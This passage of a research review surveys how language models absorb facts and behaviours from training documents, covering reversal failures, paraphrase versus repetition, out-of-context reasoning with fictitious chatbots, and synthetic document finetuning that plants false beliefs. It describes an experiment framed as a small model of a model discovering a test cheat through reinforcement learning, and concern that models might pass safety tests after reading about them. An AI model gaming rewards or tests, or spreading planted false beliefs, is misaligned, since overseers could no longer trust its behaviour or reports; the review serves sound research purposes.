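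The models failed almost completely at inverse search, the fourth task. Accuracy was near zero even when the question supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Neither using a larger model nor mixing the questions with the biographies from the start of training solved the problem. Accuracy rose only when the pretraining text placed some attributes before the name first appeared.

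The attributes had to come before the first mention of the name. In one version of the data, every sentence opened with the full name, so the attributes in one sentence came before the name in the next. This did not help, probably because the model could copy the name from earlier in the text and did not need to infer it from the attributes.

Written reasoning helps with inverse search only if the model can recall intermediate facts that lead to the answer. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses online. With *Pride and Prejudice*, which has no such numbers, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

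### Practising questions before reading the documents

The order of training stages also matters. Developers usually train on documents first and on questions and answers afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reversed this order in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They reasoned that a model that has already been trained to answer questions might store new documents in a form that suits that task.

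They used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which were new to the Llama 2 models they trained. They set aside 256 articles about films as test documents and generated questions about them that no model trained on. They used another 1,720 film articles and their questions for practice. In the test, the models had to give exact answers without the article in the prompt.

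| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All documents and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their documents, then test documents | 45.4% | 62.7% |

When training began with a round of only practice questions, the 7B model's score rose further, to 48.1%. With the usual order, the model could predict the test documents almost perfectly but correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions about them.

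Jiang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The usual order ends with questions, so the model might have forgotten the test documents by the end of training, but repeating those documents during the final stage left accuracy at 30.2%. In another comparison, they changed only the position of the practice questions. The 7B model later scored 38.2% on the test documents when each question's repetitions came just before its document's repetitions, and 27.2% when they came just after.

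Practice on questions alone barely helped the smaller model, which scored 28.6%, compared with 27.6% from the test documents without any practice. It also needed practice that linked questions to documents. The skill carried over to new subjects. After practice on topics other than film, the 7B model scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the usual order of training.

Even the best results fell well short of the 72.2% and 78.2% the two original models scored with the article in the prompt. The questions were also about facts rather than conduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* uses the opposite order for values, with documents before demonstrations, and an experiment on films cannot show which order is better for a disposition.

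### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well a model uses information in its prompt with how well it uses the same information learned in training. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the reversed questions almost perfectly when its prompt contained all the documents about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, but scored near zero when it was finetuned on them instead.

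That is worse than guessing, since the test compared the probabilities of four names. The finetuned model always assigned higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description. Finetuning had taught it which names tend to be answers, without linking them to the right descriptions.

The remedy was to have a model draw the inferences before training. Lampinen and colleagues prompted it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to work out what followed from a document when combined with all the others. They added the results to the finetuning data. The finetuned model then did about as well on the questions about celebrities as the model with everything in its prompt, and it did better on several other tests. The reversed statements were now in the training data, so this doesn't mean that finetuning had become more flexible.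 But the method saves a developer from writing those statements by hand.

Finetuning did better without this help when the facts belonged to a coherent system. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories from real relations between animals and objects, and replaced the words with invented ones. Ordinary finetuning scored above chance on reversed questions, perhaps because the model could also use other facts to infer the answers. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may assign a higher probability to "eagles are a type of bird" if it has also read that eagles have wings. But when training included only a category's parent, all the methods struggled to infer other facts about it. The experiments used only Gemini models and often relied on nonsense words, which may make the tasks harder.

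### From the situation to the trait

Suppose a developer's documents repeatedly state that "the assistant refuses bribes". This trains the model to predict "refuses bribes" after "the assistant", and "bribes" after "refuses". In use, the order is reversed, because the situation comes first and the model has to produce the refusal. For example, a contractor might offer the assistant 5% of a payment if it approves an inflated invoice, perhaps without calling this a bribe.

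This is an inference from experiments on facts and simple instructions, not dispositions such as honesty. The closest evidence is another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained Llama models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question, together with examples of the model following most of them. The models followed over 80% of the instructions without examples when the question came first, but below 7% when the answer came first, as in "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". "Refuses bribes" also puts the response before the situation.

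The comparison probably overstates the danger, because those answers were arbitrary. For example, one instruction paired a question about a favourite childhood book with *Charlotte's Web*. Pretraining data already contains many stories in which an honest official turns down money, so the model can learn to link an offer with a refusal in other ways, much as in Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy. The risk should be greatest for unusual traits that a developer has invented.

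A developer could reduce it by writing some descriptions in the order of use, with the situation before the response: "When a contractor offers the assistant money to approve an invoice, it declines." The earlier text in a document may also matter. If the first line says that the assistant refuses bribes, the model can predict every later refusal from that line and may learn less about predicting refusals from the offers. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their data, where splitting documents into separate sentences made the added inferences more useful. Some documents should therefore describe the offer before revealing the response. To test this, an experimenter could train two models on the same statements, one with the trait always first and the other with the situation first, and then offer both a bribe.

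## Repeating a text or rewriting it

Rewriting worked better than repetition in the biography experiments, but most of them trained small models from scratch on little besides biographies. Developers usually train a model on new documents after it has already learned from a great deal of real text. A developer with one page about Tern, and room for a thousand in the training data, could copy the page or have another model rewrite it. Rewriting takes more compute and can introduce errors, so it is worth doing only if it works clearly better than copying.

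### Invented passages in the middle of pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 120 fictional passages in the style of Wikipedia. One describes the fortieth government of Mars and its prime minister, Zorgon. The researchers took saved versions of the Allen Institute's first-generation OLMo models from three points in pretraining and resumed training on the original data, replacing a little of it with the passages. Each training step used a batch of about 4 million tokens.

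They divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model trained on the first group ten times in different wordings, 100 steps apart. It trained on the second group ten times in identical form, at the same intervals, and on the third group only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

Chang and colleagues tracked learning by measuring the log probability that the model gave to the last phrase of a test sentence. Each passage had fifteen test sentences. Five came directly from the passage, such as one about political reform on Mars "under Zorgon's leadership". Five reworded those sentences but kept the final phrase, and five required the model to combine several statements. The gain from an exposure was the peak log probability in the next 50 steps minus the log probability just before the exposure.

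Every exposure to a passage produced a jump, followed by a decline until the next exposure. Repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrase on all three kinds of sentence, including those that tested generalisation. Passages shown once had the highest average gain per exposure, but only because the first exposure has the largest effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. More pretraining beforehand made no clear difference.

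Forgetting followed a simple rule. If R(t) is the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak, then

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

where a is the decay constant. With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its original gain each time the interval since the last exposure grows tenfold. These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, with repetition first and paraphrase second:

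| Test sentence | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Combining several statements | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

The model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly in seven of the nine comparisons. Repetition gave better memorisation and generalisation early on, but the two schedules had reached a similar level by step 2,000. However, paraphrasing nearly closed the gap between the model's results on copied and reworded sentences. Chang and colleagues suggest that a wide gap makes a model more likely to recite a passage than to use its content.

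The experiment may understate the value of rewriting. The researchers asked GPT-4 to paraphrase "clearly and concisely", so the new versions may have left out details the test sentences needed. The reworded sentences also stayed close to the originals. A higher log probability does not guarantee that a model would answer a question correctly.

But slower forgetting is probably not the main benefit of rewriting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the model forgot faster and the advantage of paraphrase mostly disappeared. For reworded sentences at the middle checkpoint, the constants were 0.29 with repetition and 0.32 with paraphrase. Yet Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases improved answers only when batches were small.

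The decay rule also suggests how often a fact has to recur. If the line for copied sentences at the middle checkpoint continued, the gain from repetition would disappear after about 100 billion tokens, or about 3 billion with the smaller batches. Chang and colleagues propose that a model never learns facts that recur less often than some threshold like this, because it loses each gain before the next arrives. If the 100 billion figure applied to Olmo 3, a developer would need at least about 56 documents about Tern, evenly spaced through its pretraining. This estimate is rough, because Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens and expect the threshold to differ between facts.

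### From 265 books to 455 million tokens

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total. They tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions that named the title and author but did not include the text. Their method, EntiGraph, turns each book into a much larger set of documents:

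1. GPT-4 reads the book and lists its entities, which can be people, places, concepts or other things.
2. The program picks two or three entities and gives GPT-4 the whole book again, asking how they are related in it.
3. The program repeats this for every pair of entities and for many of the triplets, and collects the answers as training documents.

A book with 30 entities has 435 pairs of entities and 4,060 triplets. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the books contained.

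Yang and colleagues trained the model on this corpus twice, with ordinary web text making up about a tenth of the training data to limit forgetting. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 itself scored 51.30% without the books. The original Llama model scored 60.35% when given a retrieval system, which searches the books and puts relevant passages in the prompt. Training on EntiGraph's documents therefore produced 80% of the improvement that retrieval did.

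Training on the books themselves left the model worse than before, even though the researchers had tuned the share of ordinary text and the number of passes, settling on four. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general English, and that the books stated each fact in too few ways. Zucchet and colleagues saw related damage in their small models, where finetuning on facts about new people quickly corrupted stored facts about others.

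Training on simple rephrasings of the books worked better than training on the raw books, but improved results more slowly than EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues repeatedly rewrote every book using three prompts, for easy, medium and hard rewrites. They stopped at 38 million tokens, when EntiGraph was clearly ahead, so the experiment doesn't show what 455 million tokens of rephrasing would have achieved.

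EntiGraph's accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the corpus, up to the full 455 million tokens.

Yang and colleagues explain this curve with a model of learning as pure memorisation. Suppose one document says that Tern supplies dates to an engraver, and another says that an engraver cannot undo a cut in stone. A learner that only memorises would know both relations but not the link between Tern's answers and permanent mistakes. EntiGraph might pick "Tern" and "stone" and write that link down. It adds no new information about the world, but it states conclusions that the source leaves implicit. After t rounds, the share of all pairs that the learner knows is roughly

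A(t) = p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source relates directly, and C is the share that a reader could connect through chains of stated relations. Rewriting adds a fraction μ(k) of these indirectly connected pairs at rate aₖ. At first almost every round adds something new, so growth is linear. Growth becomes logarithmic as the easy pairs run out and the remaining ones are added more slowly. Finally the curve levels off near p + C, because rewriting cannot supply a relation that does not follow from the source. The formula closely fits the measured accuracies.

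The comparison with the raw books involves unequal amounts of training text. Four passes over the books come to 5.2 million tokens, while two passes over EntiGraph's corpus come to 910 million. Reaching 910 million tokens with the books alone would take 700 passes.

### How much a thousand exposures can store

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li again used invented biographies, this time to measure how much knowledge a model can store, in bits. Specifying one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person take about 47.6 bits. They used the model's loss on names and facts to calculate how many bits it must have learned, then divided that by its number of parameters.

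A model could store about 2 bits per parameter when it had seen each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it had seen each fact 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate, by Morris and colleagues, of about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits, the 124-million-parameter model from the earlier biography experiments could store the facts about over four million people. The 100,000 people in its training data would fill only about 2% of that capacity, so a lack of room does not explain its failure to answer questions.

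Allen-Zhu and Li also kept the number of exposures fixed and compared 1,000 passes over one biography per person with 1,000 biographies per person, nearly all different. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter either way. It was slightly lower with the repeated biographies, which they attribute to the model using some capacity to memorise sentence structure. Forty rewrites by Llama 2, seen 25 times each, gave almost the same result. But as in the earlier biography experiments, only the facts from varied biographies were extractable.

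Other text in the corpus also affects how many exposures a fact needs. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, the model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, compared with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A developer who scatters documents about Tern through web text may therefore need more of them than an experiment on a clean corpus suggests.

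### One page, a thousand times

Suppose the page about Tern is 1,000 tokens long and the developer has a budget of a million tokens. It can train on 1,000 copies, or on 1,000 different pages that carry the same content. The three studies imply different results:

| Study | 1,000 copies | 1,000 different pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Larger gains at first on every test, then usually faster forgetting | Smaller gains at first, about level later |
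| Yang and colleagues | No gain, and probably some damage to other abilities | Steady gains if the pages relate new pairs of entities, slower gains if they only rephrase |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts stored at about 2 bits per parameter, but almost none extractable | Facts stored at about 2 bits per parameter, and extractable |

Only Allen-Zhu and Li tested a thousand exposures. Chang and colleagues stopped at ten, with about 400 million tokens of other text between one exposure and the next. Ten copies spread so thinly are unlikely to cause the damage that Yang and colleagues saw when the books made up most of the training text. The two studies also differ in that Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of a phrase, while Yang and colleagues scored answers to questions.

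At ten exposures, copying a page works nearly as well as rewriting it. At a thousand, the evidence favours writing different pages, though a short page may not contain enough material for that many. A page with 15 entities has 105 pairs and 455 triplets, so EntiGraph would run out of new combinations after 560 documents.

### Later tests of both methods

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, includes a direct comparison that holds the number of exposures constant. Moonshot trained an early version of its model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

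| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Rewriting the text once and showing the model that version ten times produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained. Variety across exposures cannot explain that part of the improvement, because the model saw the same words each time. The rewritten style may have been easier to learn from. Using ten versions instead of one added another 1.6 points, a modest gain for nine more rewrites. For the final model, the developers rewrote each of the other large knowledge collections at most twice.

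Too many exact repeats can do serious harm. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports training two small models on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Loss on unseen text reached its lowest point within about five passes. By 32 passes it had risen by 2.7 to 2.8, so the models gave a typical unseen token about a sixteenth of the probability they had given it at their best. Replacing some training tokens with random ones reduced the rise to 2.0 in the larger model and 1.6 in the smaller. Random tokens add neither information nor useful paraphrases, so part of the benefit of rewriting may come from not repeating the same string.

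Rewording also seems to reach its limit early. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on facts about companies rose with the number of paraphrases per fact, but began to level off at about three. This is consistent with the slow gains from rephrasing in Yang and colleagues' experiment. *BeyondWeb* (2025) similarly reports diminishing returns from pretraining on synthetic text that lacks variety of style.

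EntiGraph's gains have not been steady in every setting either. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, used the same 265 books to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 700 million tokens. They compared EntiGraph with rephrasing, synthetic questions and answers, and Active Reading. Active Reading, introduced in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), has a model invent its own study strategies for each document and then apply them. With all four methods, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval. It may have levelled off here and not in Yang and colleagues' experiment because Han and colleagues generated their documents with Llama models rather than GPT-4. Yang and colleagues' formula also predicts an eventual plateau.

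Han and colleagues suspect that rephrasing and Active Reading produce many styles but repeat the same topics, while EntiGraph covers many topics in much the same style. Mixing the three kinds of document barely helped, but combining Active Reading documents with questions and answers helped more. Accuracy then kept rising with the logarithm of the token count and reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. Accuracy reached 68.2% when they also asked for each document to focus on a particular question about the book.

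Replacing half of the documents about the books with questions gave better results than using only the documents, even when the questions were about medical records. This suggests that questions partly teach a general skill of recalling what the model has learned, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with practice questions. Questions about the books worked better still, so they also taught specific facts.

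*SPA* (2026) reports that a small, fixed set of carefully written prompts matched or beat more complex generation methods on three benchmarks. Generators trained by reinforcement learning could lose diversity as they produced more text. A developer therefore has to check the documents for variety rather than assume that a larger corpus or a more sophisticated generator will provide it.

The amount of rewriting needed also depends on the model's size. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the books contain, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many. In their preliminary tests, accuracy fell when the documents omitted details such as the story's title and author. For Tern, this would mean naming the assistant in every document, since a page about an unnamed assistant may teach the model little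 about Tern.

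## Fictitious chatbots: acting on a description without examples

Most of the experiments so far tested models on facts rather than behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of whether a model adopts a behaviour it has only seen described. They trained models on statements such as "Pangolin answers in German", then asked for Pangolin's reply to an English question.

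The researchers worried that a model that has read papers about a safety test might pass it at the first attempt, even if it behaves badly elsewhere. To do this, the model needs out-of-context reasoning, a term that Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, applies only to non-trivial inferences. In the Pangolin test, the prompt does not mention German or give an example of a German reply, and the model has to answer without first writing out what it knows about Pangolin. A developer who trains a model on documents about Tern relies on the same ability.

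### Copies, paraphrases and demonstrations

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Such tasks were already familiar to the models from pretraining, so the main difficulty was connecting each name to the right task. The test prompt gave the chatbot's name and an input, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply. Each chatbot had 100 test questions, and the main score was the average accuracy over all seven.

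| Training data for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 300 identical copies of each description | At most 6% |
| Identical copies, with demonstrations of other chatbots | About 0% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | 17% |
| 300 paraphrases, with demonstrations of other chatbots | 37% |

Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Training on the identical copies for five passes worked no better than training on them once.

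ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the researchers checked by hand that none showed a chatbot performing its task. Extra exposure can't explain the improvement, because the model was still trained on only 300 descriptions of each chatbot. But the paraphrases also varied the order of name and task, and some added new details, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of paraphrase diversity from the effect of order.

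The demonstrations came from three additional chatbots, with 50 examples for each. One was described as speaking French, and its examples showed it replying in French. A model could learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, then apply this to chatbots without examples. This worked only when the descriptions were worded in many ways, perhaps because the model could not otherwise retrieve them in a new context.

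The 37% average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Give a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Name the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% |
| Extract a name from a text | 0% | 10% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

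The easiest task only required the model to repeat a phrase from the description, which is close to recitation. Without that task, the largest model's average would be about 25% and the smallest model's below 2%. With this prompt, no GPT-3 model managed to answer in German, the task in the paper's best-known example.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with the largest model averaging between 19% and 42% across five formats. The best format was the one used in the training demonstrations, and it can lead a model to state its description before it replies. When Berglund and colleagues added an example of another chatbot following its description, intended as a hint, accuracy in one format fell from 34% to 8%.

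Mixing the descriptions with ordinary web text mattered less. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different set of tasks, larger models again did better.

### Recalling a description and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could recall each chatbot's task when asked in wordings they had not seen in training. With enough data, even the smallest model recalled the tasks almost perfectly but rarely performed them, whereas larger models learned to do both from fewer examples.

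Training on "Pangolin answers in German" raises

P("German" | "Pangolin answers in")

but the test depends on

P(a German reply | an English question to Pangolin).

To succeed, the model has to retrieve the description from the name, apply it to its own reply, and carry out the task. A recall question requires only the first step.

Small models also have trouble with the last step. When Berglund and colleagues put the task description in the prompt, so that the models did not have to remember it, the smaller models still did worse than the larger ones. Every model did better with the description in the prompt than with the description only in its training data. The largest GPT-3 outperformed the version with 6.7 billion parameters in both cases, but by more when the description was in the prompt.

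Even a perfect score would not show that a description governs behaviour in the sense used for Tern. The prompt names the chatbot, which strongly cues the model to recall its description, and only the language of the question favours an English reply.

### A description split between two documents

In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a company called Latent. Some training documents said that Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none contained both facts. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had the best average score, at 9%, and scores on most tasks were close to zero. However, with one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most questions to Latent's assistant in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts.

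Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested newer models on simpler pairs of facts. For instance, they trained models on the fact that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate example, on the fact that Hay was born in a city called Showing. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all learned the separate facts, and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though their training had included such questions about 450 other groups of names.

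Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when only one of the facts was new. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator without writing out the intermediate step. Its accuracy on questions with one new fact averaged about 20%.

More recent models are much better at combining facts they know from pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models two-step questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler text. Without the filler,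 they scored 17% and 46%.

Greenblatt's questions did not involve newly planted facts, so they don't show whether the latest models could connect two documents about Pangolin. A developer should still put Tern's name, its maker and its behaviour in the same document where possible. It may also help to compare Tern to something the model already knows, such as a careful reference librarian, because the model can then draw on what it learned in pretraining about how such a librarian behaves. This resembles the experiment with Scala, though that experiment's 20% accuracy is a weak basis for relying on the approach.

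### Learning which source to believe

Web text about a real assistant will contain contradictions. Berglund and colleagues tested how a model handles them by inventing two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that reported different tasks for the same 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the largest GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

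The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, 92% when they had agreed with it in three-quarters of cases, and 60% when they were evenly split. The model had therefore learned which outlet to rely on for a new chatbot. But this test only required it to recall the description, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable source's version were inconclusive.

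A source's past reliability can also affect what a model learns from later training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which labelled its source. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with one source's statements and contradicted the other's.

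The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, but without questions. It answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement came from the source that had been reliable. The training loss was almost the same for both sources, so the model predicted both kinds of statement about equally well but made more use of those from the reliable source. The effect was small, though greater in larger models, and appeared only when the famous person's name came at the end of the statement.

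When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a completely new label than on those with the reliable one. This result does not fit a simple account of trust, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it.

### A reward that only one model found

A description that rarely changes a model's replies may still matter if reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Berglund and colleagues trained one version of LLaMA 7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin. A control version had the same training without the descriptions of Pangolin. Neither saw an example of Pangolin replying. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which they wrote one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin and received the reward

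R(y) = s(y) + 10 · g(y)

where y is the review, s(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive it is, and g(y) is 1 if it is in German and 0 if it is not. The prompts were in English and did not mention German. An English review could therefore earn at most 1 point, while any German review earned at least 10.

The researchers ran this stage 50 times for each version. The control learned to write more positive reviews, but it never found the bonus for German, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. After 500 updates, the version trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, with an average reward of 9.16.

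Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model produces, so a model that never writes in German never receives the bonus. In the earlier test, LLaMA 7B had answered as Pangolin in German about 9% of the time, so a similar model would probably receive the bonus quickly. The description only had to produce occasional German replies, which the reward could then make common.

This could help or harm a developer. A description of honesty might lead a model to give more honest replies, which later training could reinforce, but a description of how to cheat on a test might help a model find the cheat. Berglund and colleagues designed their experiment as a small version of the cheating case.

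After this training, the model also answered in German slightly more often when the prompt named other chatbots. The increase for Barracuda, which the descriptions said speaks French, was about a tenth of that for Pangolin, and the increase for Narwhal, described in this experiment as speaking Spanish, was smaller still. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the model was now ignoring the descriptions, but these results show that it still picked up the habit of answering in German mainly for Pangolin. The share of Spanish replies for Narwhal also rose, from 0.01% to 0.15%, which might be a faint sign that the model had become more inclined to follow descriptions in general.

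### A direction in the model's activations

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later studied related effects in Gemma 3 12B. Their paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offers a possible explanation of how training on one kind of text can change behaviour in another. In one case, they trained the model to choose the safer of two options without telling it which was safer. Afterwards, it described itself as cautious.

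They used low-rank adaptation on a single layer and examined what it added to the model's activations. The additions pointed along almost the same line for different words, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training had done something close to

h′ = h + c · v

where h is the original activation, v is a fixed direction and c is the size of the push. When the researchers instead trained only such a direction, it worked about as well as low-rank adaptation on most of their tasks. In the model trained to choose safe options, the words most closely associated with v included "cautious" and "lowering", as well as words for reduction in several other languages.

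Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of caution, which it used both to make choices and to describe itself. Pushing its activations towards that representation would change both. If the same is true of honesty, documents about an honest assistant could also affect how the model behaves.

But Wang and colleagues did not test descriptions of chatbots. A constant push also could not explain the whole Pangolin result, because pushing every activation towards German would make all seven chatbots speak it. For tasks about invented names for cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the direction only where the name appeared. A similar push at the word "Pangolin" would fit the small spillover to other chatbots. The mechanism is also uncertain because separate training runs for the same function produced quite different directions.

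Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, connect such successes with hallucination, a common type of error. They argue that models draw inferences by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other. In experiments on five language models, they found that this process produced correct generalisations when the concepts were causally related and hallucinations when they were not. If models learn about characters in the same way, a model could treat an incidental detail in every document about Tern as part of the reason Tern is honest.

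### What later models do

The original experiments used GPT-3, from 2020, and the first LLaMA models, from early 2023. These base models were far weaker than current models, so their scores provide little evidence of how often a current model would act on a description. Tests of later models have had mixed results.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the opposite inference, from behaviour to character. They finetuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies showed one of these behaviours, and asked the model its name.

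After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. Its training data never paired that name with an example of German, so it had to connect them through the description. But it also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any example replies. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words that begin with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did not succeed with any of the three.

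Imran and colleagues also tested whether a description makes a behaviour easier to train. They finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. The model already trained on the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while one not trained on them took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit. As in the experiment with film reviews, the description had the most effect once later training rewarded or demonstrated the behaviour.

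The model's account of itself changed differently. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the rounds began. Its behaviour had nevertheless moved closer to Axolotl's, and it still used more words that begin with vowels than the control did.

In October 2026, Hahm, Jin and colleagues reported in *Behavioral Couplings* that descriptions alone still had almost no effect on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. They trained each model on 1,000 varied documents about a fictitious character, mixed with web text. When given questions that could bring out the character's behaviours, the models showed them in 0% or nearly 0% of replies. These questions were about the model itself, such as which tree it liked best, whereas Berglund and colleagues named the chatbot whose reply they wanted. The models had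 no cue to answer as the character until they were finetuned further on one of its behaviours, which brought out another.

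## False facts planted through synthetic documents

Hahm and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 documents about a character, and the models almost never acted like it. Experiments on false facts about the world have used many more documents, with more success. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 documents written as if bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In their example, the trained model estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance budget by reasoning from ovens running at 450°F. The fact was therefore usable as well as extractable, even though it contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining.

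### From an imagined world to a training corpus

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* by extending earlier pipelines at Anthropic. They start with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true, and summarise it as a list of key facts. For each key fact, a language model proposes types of document, then ideas, then full texts, much as in the study of unverbalised evaluation awareness. The model then criticises and revises every document, a step that Wang and colleagues added.

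The universe context helps keep the documents consistent about what follows from a false fact. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, unless something else kept it the same. Documents written from a one-sentence claim could contradict each other on this. The context also supplies evidence. For the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, it includes a researcher called Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades and a mechanism in the brain. When a user later asked the trained model to repair a trading algorithm, the model proposed building in this effect and cited Marconi's research.

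Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, usually one per model, from four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
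| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

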